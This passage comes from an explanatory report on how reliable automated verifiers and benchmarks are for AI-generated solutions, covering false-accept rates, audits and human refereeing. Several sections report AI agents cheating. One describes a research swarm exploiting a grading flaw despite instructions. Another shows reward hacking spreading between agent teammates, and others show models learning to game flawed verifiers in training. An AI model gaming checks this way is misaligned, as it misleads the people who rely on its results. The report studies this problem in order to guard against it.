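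The size of the gap also depends on the reviewers and the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool with only one maintainer in the study. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

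METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of such patches, maintainers found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This result looks very different from that of OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model kept failing. Correcting for METR's own estimate of wrongly rejected patches barely changed the results.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a patch works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written patches that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Nearly half changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

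In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these patches also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had improved anything. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found a similar weakness in 86,156 changes that AI agents had made to test files. About 80 per cent contained only weak checks of the program's results, or no explicit checks. A test without explicit checks can fail if the program crashes, but it passes if the program runs without crashing and returns the wrong answer.

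## How much does one accepted solution prove?

Suppose a test suite accepts only one in every 200 wrong patches. If far fewer than one in 200 patches are correct, most of the patches it accepts will be wrong. So how much an acceptance proves depends on both how hard the problem is and how good the verifier is.

### The chance that an accepted solution is real

Let p be the chance, before anyone runs the verifier, that an attempt is the intended achievement. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts such an attempt, and f the chance that it accepts any other attempt. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an accepted solution is real is

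pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t = 0.95, f = 0.005 and p is 1 per cent, a million attempts include 10,000 real solutions, and the verifier accepts 9,500 of them. It also accepts 4,950 of the other 990,000 attempts, so about 66 per cent of the accepted solutions are real. If p is 0.01 per cent, it accepts 95 real solutions and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of the accepted solutions are real. The last column of the table shows a verifier with a false-accept rate 100 times lower.

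| Chance that an attempt is real (p) | Accepted solutions that are real, f = 0.5% | Accepted solutions that are real, f = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

When a problem becomes 100 times harder, the verifier has to accept wrong solutions about 100 times less often to give the same confidence. A flaw that hardly matters on student exercises can therefore ruin a benchmark of open problems. Accepting more of the real solutions helps much less. Raising t from 0.95 to 1 only increases the 66 per cent to 67.

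Nobody knows p for an unsolved problem, but past results give a rough idea. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős with one attempt at each, so p was about 3 per cent. At that rate, about 85 per cent of the solutions accepted by a verifier with f = 0.005 would be correct.

A false-accept rate of 0.5 per cent is also optimistic for some verifiers. In Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems, 200 of the answers its AI verifier passed could be graded, and only 13 of those were meaningfully correct. If there was one answer per problem and the verifier rejected few correct answers, then about 2 per cent of all answers were correct (p) and the verifier accepted about 27 per cent of the wrong ones (f).

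### Repeated attempts

If each wrong attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing, a thousand independent wrong attempts produce five false accepts on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of being correct, a thousand attempts have only about a 9 per cent chance of producing a real solution that the verifier accepts.

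Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes, but it doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) pointed out that this caps a solver's accuracy no matter how much computing it uses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula for a solver that submits a random accepted answer. The chance that the solver submits a correct answer is the chance that at least one attempt passes, multiplied by the fraction pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) given above.

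With p at 1 per cent, ten attempts give about a 9 per cent chance of success, whether the verifier's false-accept rate f is 0.005 or zero. After a hundred attempts, the chance is 50 per cent if f is 0.005 and 62 per cent if f is zero. After a thousand, it is 66 per cent if f is 0.005 and more than 99.9 per cent if f is zero.

Extra attempts can do harm if accepting a wrong solution causes damage, such as a bug in released software. Stroebl and colleagues found that in such cases the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a solution that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

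The number of submissions may also understate the number of attempts. EinsteinArena publishes its verifiers, and Bianchi and colleagues note that agents can run them locally and submit only when they have a credible improvement. An observer can't tell whether an accepted submission followed ten private attempts or a million.

A false-accept rate measured with one model may not hold for another. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are apparently harder for a fixed set of tests to catch.

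Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' *accepted* programs were wrong more often. This is consistent with stronger models' wrong programs passing more often, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and all the correct programs pass. With the false-accept rates above, about 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's.

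### When errors are not independent

The calculation for a thousand attempts assumes that each wrong attempt passes or fails by chance, independently of the others. But most verifiers are fixed programs that always return the same verdict for the same answer.

Suppose 995 of 1,000 problems have perfect verifiers, while the other five each have a hole that lets every wrong attempt pass. The average false-accept rate is still 0.5 per cent, but a thousand wrong attempts at one problem will either all fail or all pass. For a problem chosen at random, the chance of any false accept is therefore 0.5 per cent, rather than the roughly 99 per cent it would be if each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of passing. Real holes usually take some searching to find, so the chance rises with more attempts. Once someone has found a hole, everyone who learns of it can use it.

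Such holes seem to be common in software tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites Rajan's audit of two sets of programming tasks, which found that the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Running the same verifier twice therefore adds little. A fixed program gives the same verdict each time, so in the hardest case in the table, the chance that a solution is real stays at 2 per cent after a second acceptance. If the verifier's errors were random, a second acceptance would raise that chance to 78 per cent. Similar solutions from several models don't help much either if all the models could have found the same hole in the verifier. If many solvers suddenly succeed on a problem that no one had solved, a hole becomes a more likely explanation.

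AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15 per cent expected if the judges had erred independently. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, so an acceptance by majority vote was slightly weaker evidence than a single acceptance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, extra verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

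Correct answers are not independent either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts at another set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems p is close to zero, so an accepted solution deserves much less trust than it would at the average p.

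### How often AI agents use a hole they find

In September 2026, The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* mentioned that DeepMind had run 100 agents on 71 formalised conjectures and found that 14 per cent cheated after being told not to. The primary source is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues. Clark (2026) describes it more fully in *Import AI 472*.

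The agents all ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and could exchange messages. Every accepted solution went into a shared library. The problems came from Formal Conjectures and ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures. In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found an exploitable flaw in the grading system, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

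Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, but 34 of the 71 accepted solutions, or 48 per cent, were false. Nine agents used the hole readily, and five more did so after hesitating, because they saw others getting ahead. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never learned of the hole because the problems ran out so quickly. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 cheated, or 37 per cent. This was a single run with one model, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

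The run shows why assuming a constant false-accept rate can be misleading. Every accepted solution was genuine before the discovery and false afterwards, although nobody had changed the verifier. An auditor who checked only the first 37 solutions would have found no problem.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such behaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report the fault.

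When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats limited the spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

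Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But in another experiment that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish a general ranking of models. The rates probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary work, because they come from tasks that agents could not pass honestly. Still, they are strong evidence that when agents share their work, their attempts are not independent.

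### Training against a flawed verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a shortcut scores well, training can teach the model to use it.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this with train puzzles. The solver sees which trains go east and which go west, and has to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A simple verifier accepted the list because the list gave the right direction for every train, much as the earlier verifier accepted a table of fifty primes. Helff and colleagues detected such answers by renaming the trains and checking whether the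 answer still worked, as a real rule would.

In tests by Helff and colleagues, the models with this kind of training, including GPT-5, used the shortcut, while the others never did. GPT-5-mini used it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Shortcuts were also concentrated among the harder puzzles. Because the models with and without this training differed in many other ways, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. The gap between the score in training and the score after renaming kept growing with the simple verifier, but stayed near zero with a verifier that renamed the trains.

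Training can also make real performance worse while the verifier's score improves. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 steps of training against one flawed verifier lowered a model's true score from 0.731 to 0.667, although that verifier scored it at 0.940 by the end. Training against an exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871. One of the other kinds of flaw tested did not harm training.

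*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the training score rose sharply, but the score from a panel of stronger judges soon levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, this model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end.

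### Why random errors do less harm

Other experiments found that training can still work well when the verifier makes many errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals. At 30 per cent the loss was about two points, and from 40 per cent it was substantial. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the true losses could be somewhat greater.

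This works because training depends on how each answer compares with the others in its group. Reversing a group's results reverses the direction in which the model is pushed. If 20 per cent of groups are reversed, the average push is still in the right direction, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength. At 50 per cent, the pushes cancel out.

A fixed hole rewards the same wrong answer every time, so its effect does not cancel out as random errors can. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors do not represent such holes. When they replaced the tests with a small AI judge, the model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a larger judge, it was 0.871. They ran each judge only once.

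*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares random verifier errors with a wrong target, using school-level arithmetic problems. Randomly reversing 10 per cent of the verifier's verdicts had no measurable effect. Reversing 30 per cent preserved 61 and 83 per cent of the normal improvement in accuracy in two runs. But when the verifier checked only the format of the answer, the model learned to use the right format 97 per cent of the time and achieved 30 and 16 per cent of the normal improvement in accuracy.

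Even gaps that remain in the tests throughout training may do little damage. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with about a hundred different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. The weaker tests did reward bad code, since an audit of 2,821 solutions suspected of being wrongly accepted confirmed real mistakes in about 48 per cent.

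Zhang's results probably differ from those on the train puzzles because no single shortcut worked across Zhang's tasks. Each task's check accepted particular wrong programs that the model already sometimes wrote. Learning to write the ones accepted on one task would not help with the next, whereas listing names works on every train puzzle. Zhang's models were also small and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger model or longer training might give a different result. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false accepts did cause training to stall or collapse. The outcome depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate.

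### Accepted solutions that held up

Many accepted solutions have survived expert review. The presentation of the 2-adic Galois group later received a full proof, and experts confirmed all six of GPT-5.6 Sol Max's solutions to unsolved HorizonMath problems. Six out of six is encouraging, but if 39 per cent of such solutions were false, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all six were correct.

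The 594-ball arrangement on EinsteinArena held up despite a long search by many agents because the final check was exact. If f is zero, extra attempts can't produce a false accept. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on people to look for cheating by reading transcripts from each of its published evaluations of AI capabilities. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute knows of no undetected cheating in those results.

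Reviewers can add much more confidence than a second run of the same program. Suppose an expert approves 99 per cent of real solutions and 5 per cent of false ones, and makes mistakes independently of the verifier. Approval then raises the chance that a solution is real from 66 per cent to 97 per cent, or from 2 per cent to only about 27 per cent. The gain is smaller if the expert and the verifier tend to accept the same false solutions, for example because both rely on the same mistaken statement of the problem.

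## How are verifiers audited?

Trust in an accepted solution should depend largely on how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. A benchmark builder can look for false accepts and false rejects before anyone submits a serious attempt. Most of the methods take little effort, but each finds only certain kinds of error.

### Submissions whose verdict is already clear

A natural first test is to check that the verifier accepts a correct solution. Unsolved problems have no known solutions, so Epoch AI tests its Open Problems verifiers on warm-up problems, which are variants with known solutions. The book Ramsey problem suits this method well because Wesley's construction gives a correct graph for n = 99, almost the largest case in the prompt. The setter can use it to check that the verifier handles a graph with 394 points.

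Testing a verifier on correct solutions can reveal only false rejects. Suppose the programmer mistakenly lets each joined pair of points have up to n − 1 common neighbours instead of n − 2. Every correct graph still passes. To expose the mistake, the setter has to submit a wrong graph that only just breaks the rule. For n = 2, the graph formed by the corners and edges of a triangular prism works. It contains two triangles, which the problem forbids, but no joined pair has more than one common neighbour, so the faulty verifier accepts it. For large n, a random graph would be a poor test because it would probably break the rule by a wider margin.

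Easier variants also leave some parts of a verifier untested. Someone checking the verifier for the Galois group of Q₂ could try the same code on the 3-adic numbers, whose Galois group has a known presentation. That would test the code that counts extensions, but not the stored counts for Q₂. An easier variant cannot show whether the full problem has a shortcut the setter overlooked.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* test their Lean definitions similarly, by proving simple facts about them. The library contains 2,144 of these test statements, and 98 per cent have proofs. Trying to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients described earlier. But a conjecture can be faulty even when its definitions are correct. The Lean version of Green's question should cover only large N, and no test of "prime" or "composite"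 would have shown this.

### Reading the code, and submitting nothing

Epoch AI also has people and frontier AI models review the verifiers' code. A reviewer who compared the code with the problem could spot the slip about common neighbours without thinking of the prism. A mistake that the code and the problem share is harder to notice. The verifier for the prime table had no bug, so a reviewer would have had to ask what else could produce fifty correct primes.

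People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to Formal Conjectures. Before the library's release in May 2025, outside experts audited its set-up and first problems. Reviewers now use language models to compare each statement with its source, and run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. A later audit still found 14 unfaithful statements in a set of 100.

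A tester can also submit something that plainly solves nothing. For example, a verifier for a packing problem might accept an arrangement when every distance between points is at least 1. This form of the rule rejects NaN, as explained earlier. But an empty list has no distances to violate the rule, so the verifier accepts a packing with no points and length zero unless it also checks the number of points. For software, the equivalent is a patch that changes no code. Some tests that came with AI-written speed improvements passed just as well without the improvements, and running them on the unchanged code would have exposed this.

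Empty submissions find only the most obvious holes in a check. The tester should then write the easiest program that might pass, such as the table of primes or the knot program that returns True unless a published test rules it out. Anyone who had tried this on the fluid simulator would probably have noticed that a program could pass without a grid. An AI system can do this too if told to pass the check without solving the problem. If it fails, a stronger model may still find a hole.

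### When the solvers agree with one another and not with the key

The answers that several systems give to a problem are evidence about its verifier. Epoch AI's older benchmark, FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, consists of difficult problems whose answers the contributors already know. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI corrected the statement of one public problem in January 2026. Several models had been returning 281,718,171,540, the right answer to the misstated question.

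Solvers who make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same twelve-digit number, so when solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should rework the problem. The fault may be in the question, the key, the grading program or the models, which often share mistakes. In the software tasks described earlier, identical figures from three models pointed to a scale factor that the specification had never defined.

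This method works only for problems with essentially one right answer, which rules out problems where two very different graphs can both be correct for the same n. It also finds false rejects much more easily than false accepts, because models that all exploit the same flaw in the verifier agree with both the verifier and each other. One way to look for false accepts is to run two accepted programs on new cases and compare their outputs.

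A second verifier helps too, if another programmer writes it from the problem statement without looking at the first. The cross-check in OEIS Open exposed defective statements and a resource limit that was too low. But two programmers who start from the same faulty statement will probably write verifiers with the same fault.

### Letting AI systems attack the statements

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures keep checking each statement for as long as it stays in the library. When one of the regular AlphaProof runs exposes a misformalization, they revise the statement, and later runs test the new version. They also send corrections to the sources, and Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his website in response.

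These runs can catch mistakes that simple tests of definitions cannot, such as a missing hypothesis. But they work only when the mistake makes the statement easy to settle, so they miss a mistake that turns one hard conjecture into another. Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audit were at least as hard as the intended problems.

Automated proof search can miss flawed statements. AlphaProof ran ten times on the audited set at each of two search budgets and disproved none of the 100 statements, although four were unprovable as written.

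Such runs also show when a problem is no longer open, or never was. The maintainers of a separate set of 100 supposedly open conjectures have since reclassified 17 as solved. Three of these already had solutions in the literature.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before its round of ten research problems, contributors tried their candidate problems on several AI models through a service that did not retain the data. They dropped two because the answers followed quickly from published results. Such a trial can reveal an easy route that the setter missed, but only if the models available at the time can find it.

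### The audit of FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 shows how many errors can remain after expert review. To answer a problem, an AI system submits a short program that returns a number or other mathematical object, and a script compares the result with the answer key. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a random sample received a second review. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites the original release's estimate that 7 per cent of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the key or script.

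On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* add up as follows.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
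|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final total of 147 faulty problems is about thirty more than in May, when a third of the problems were flagged. Either the AI review was unfinished then, or people found errors it had missed. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers, probably because research-level problems are harder to repair.

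The audit found faults at six times the rate Epoch AI had originally estimated. One likely reason is that reviewers seldom redo several days of work. They can judge whether a question is clear and an argument plausible, but they can easily miss a slip near the end of a long calculation. An AI system can attempt the whole calculation for every problem, so a person only has to examine the cases where something seems wrong. But if a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, it is unlikely to flag the problem, so the remaining errors may be ones that AI systems tend to share.

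Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". Every model's score rose on version 2, while the rankings stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the old benchmark's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers and affected all the models alike. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

The errors also affected what people inferred from the old scores. Before the audit, Epoch AI had estimated that the models then available, taken together and rerun many times, could solve at most about 70 per cent of the problems. It treated the rest mainly as too hard for the models, but on some of them a correct answer would probably have been marked wrong.

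Fable 5's results also give a rough upper limit on the errors left in version 2. Epoch AI designs the problems so that a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right, so a key that matches a model's answer is probably correct, unless both contain the same mistake. If all the matching keys are correct, at most about 13 per cent of the keys in Tiers 1–3 are wrong.

Most of these faults were in the questions and answer keys, and they differ from the misspecification that worries the builders of Open Problems. A script with a wrong key rejects the right answer even though its comparison works, and somebody can repair it by working out the right number. An open problem usually has no key. The main danger is that the verifier accepts an object or program that its setter did not want, and correcting a number won't fix that. The 42 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how many Open Problems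 verifiers are faulty, but it does show that expert review can miss most of the errors in a benchmark.

The grading program is sometimes at fault too. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the grader for one Tier 4 problem had been marking correct answers as wrong. Five models or model settings gained credit when Epoch AI regraded their old answers.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

Testing before launch cannot cover solutions that nobody has imagined, so the last check comes after a solution passes. When an Open Problems verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page and tells the relevant mathematicians, including those who proposed the problem. It counts the solution only after a mathematician confirms it.

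First Proof has no automatic verifier and relies on people alone to grade submissions. Its second round had thirty referees, three for each problem, who worked mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026. They had 39 submissions to grade instead of 40 because server errors stopped one of the four AI systems from answering one problem.

The review was double-blind. The submissions carried random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written each one. One referee, however, revealed their identity by complaining that a submission cited other papers on the subject but not the referee's own.

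The referees gave most weight to correctness, and the editors turned their recommendations into one verdict for each submission.

| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor exposition or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
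| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission, and for two others the best verdict was major revisions. The editors rejected all four submissions for the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician in the field correcting the error. The revision was minor if the referee would trust that correction without checking it. This is a sensible test for a benchmark, because it separates gaps that any specialist can fill from gaps that contain the real difficulty.

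The referees still disagreed sometimes. On a problem in computability theory, one considered a submission essentially flawless while another asked for minor revisions to its wording. For a submission about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, they debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions because it relied on a claim that does not appear in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time looking for a proof, they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. A referee of a submission on von Neumann algebras also hesitated between rejection and major revisions. None of this affected whether the three submissions passed.

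Referees can catch errors that take knowledge of the literature to spot. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered the problem in metric geometry by quoting an equivalent theorem and attributing it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, the same model treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, a mistake that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to isolate.

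Lean would have rejected both arguments, since neither model nor library could have supplied the missing proofs. But Lean does not check attribution. Three submissions closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places down to its labels, without properly crediting it. They still passed because the editors had ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions.

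Human checkers also make mistakes, and First Proof did not measure how often its referees approved a wrong proof. One referee called a solution mathematically sound but found its technical arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A tired expert is most likely to miss an error in a long proof written like that.

The computing cost ranged from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a University of California, Los Angeles system that makes many calls to the same model. Abouzaid and colleagues do not give the cost of the refereeing, but say that each referee received modest research funding. If all thirty attended both days, the meeting alone took 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per submission.

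That rate is hard to sustain when AI systems produce results in bulk. The mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 covered 372 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). At a day and a half each, refereeing one solution to every problem would take about 560 expert-days. Even for results with Lean proofs, four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

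Automatic checking saves the most expert time when it leaves people with a small, well-defined question, such as whether a Lean statement matches the original problem.

### Should outsiders be able to see the verifier?

Making a verifier public lets anyone audit it, but also lets anyone search it for holes to exploit. EinsteinArena's verifiers are public, and Bianchi and colleagues also give each problem a discussion board where agents can warn others about faults, though an agent that finds a hole may prefer to exploit it. Epoch AI also published the problems and all the code for FrontierMath Erdős.

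Epoch AI keeps the Open Problems verifiers private but sells access to anyone who wants it, mainly to help pay the mathematicians who create the problems. OpenAI was the only buyer when Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in July 2026. Other people can email Epoch AI a solution and ask it to run the verifier, but they get a verdict and can't see how the program reached it.

This arrangement restricts auditing more than it restricts attacks. A company that can run a verifier privately can make as many attempts as it likes and may also train a model against the verifier. An independent mathematician looking for mistakes has to buy access or rely on Epoch AI's own tests.

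Epoch AI checks for unfair advantages on FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, which OpenAI funded, by withholding some problems or solutions from OpenAI and comparing a model's scores on the shared and withheld sets. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1 but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the withheld ones.

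Neither difference was statistically significant, and an advantage from seeing the solutions should have appeared in both. But the samples are small, so the result for Tiers 1–3 is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 percentage points.

Open problems have no known solutions to withhold, but a seller could withhold some of the test cases from buyers. If a program passed the cases its developer could see and failed the others, it would probably be relying on a flaw in the verifier or a stored table of answers. Withholding cases matters for problems such as the one about knots, where the verifier's value depends on a hidden challenge set. It matters much less for an exact object such as a Hadamard matrix, which is either correct or not, because publishing a sound test for one gives nobody a way to cheat.

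A benchmark builder can also publish the verifier's code and keep only the challenge cases secret, or release everything once a problem is solved and retired. By then nobody can gain from exploiting a flaw in the verifier, and outsiders can check whether the accepted solution did so.

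## What is done once a gap is found?

Someone who finds a fault in a verifier can respond in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Repair | Fault it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the program | A bug | Somebody has to mark the old answers again |
| Enlarge the challenge set | A program can pass without a general method | The setter needs new cases that she can mark |
| Rewrite the prompt | The verifier can't read some forms of answer | The new wording may exclude correct answers |
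| Restate the problem | The setter overlooked an easy answer | People have to agree on what the setter wanted |
| Require a proof | A pass is only evidence | Correct answers without a proof fail |
| Rescore under a new version number | Many faults at once | Old and new scores are not comparable |
| Remove the problem | Nobody can repair the fault cheaply | The benchmark loses a question |

Fixing a faulty check takes little work if the old answers still exist, as they did when Epoch AI regraded a Tier 4 problem in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 gained credit for that problem and for a second faulty one. Two problems out of 48 account for about four percentage points of the score.

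A problem is easier to restate when the person who set it is still alive. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved another Tier 4 problem, its contributor, Joel Hass, suggested a harder formulation, which the model also solved. Erdős had died, so other people had to choose the missing condition for Erdős 728.

It is hard to predict how much work a required proof will take. The Lean proof of the unit distance result was 1.2 million lines long, but one for a problem discussed below was about 6,300.

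A new version number lets people tell corrected scores from old ones, and Epoch AI kept version 1 of FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 available when it released version 2. But a fair comparison may require rerunning old models, and companies withdraw them. When Epoch AI tried to find the first model that could solve one open problem, it could not test Gemini 3 Pro because Google no longer offered it.

### Closing one hole and opening another

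Suppose the mathematician from the start of this report learns that her verifier has accepted a table of fifty primes. She then limits programs to 1,000 characters. The table contains one prime of each length from 1 to 50 digits, which is 1,275 digits in total, so it no longer fits. But a general method with a careful primality test might need 3,000 characters, and the verifier would now reject it.

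The limit doesn't even stop tables. The smallest prime with n digits is only slightly larger than 10ⁿ⁻¹. For example, the smallest with four digits is 1,009, or 1,000 + 9. A program can store the fifty differences in fewer than 200 characters and add each one to the matching power of ten. The verifier then rejects a correct general method and accepts a shorter table.

She could instead test longer numbers without announcing the lengths. Both tables would fail, but a general method that takes 50 seconds at n = 50 and more than the permitted minute at n = 80 would also fail unless she relaxes the time limit.

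Before adopting a stricter rule, a setter can run it on every correct solution she has. This won't tell her how the rule treats correct solutions that nobody has thought of yet, which are the kind an open problem attracts. She can partly remedy this by having a person read some of the rejected submissions.

### Five removals

Epoch AI's change log for FrontierMath: Open Problems lists five removals between March and September 2026.

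| Date | Problem | Had AI solved it? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Explicit deformations of algebras | Yes | A solution would not be publishable in its own right |
| 31 July | Knots with unknotting number one | No | The verifier would not detect correct solutions reliably enough |
| 31 July | Surface with many singular points | No | The same |
| 31 July | Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | Yes | Below the minimum notability |
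| 16 September | Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | No | Any counterexample may be too large to check |

The log dates the first removal to 5 March, while the problem's own page gives 12 March. The problem concerned algebras, here meaning systems of polynomials in which certain expressions count as zero. In the one-variable algebra, t²² counts as zero, so every element is a combination of 22 building blocks: 1, t, t², ..., t²¹. The "spider" algebra has three variables, x, y and z, whose eighth powers count as zero, as does the product of any two different variables. This also leaves 22 building blocks, 1 and the first seven powers of each variable. The task was to write down a family of algebras that depends smoothly on a number ε and is the spider at ε = 0 and the one-variable algebra at every other value.

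*Explicit deformation of a spider algebra to a curvilinear scheme* (Turturean, 2026) gives a smaller example of such a family, defined by the relations x² = εy, xy = 0 and y² = 0. When ε = 0, the products x², xy and y² are all zero, which gives a small spider algebra with building blocks 1, x and y. When ε is not zero, y = x²/ε, so x alone generates the algebra, and x³ = εxy = 0. The result is the one-variable algebra with three building blocks.

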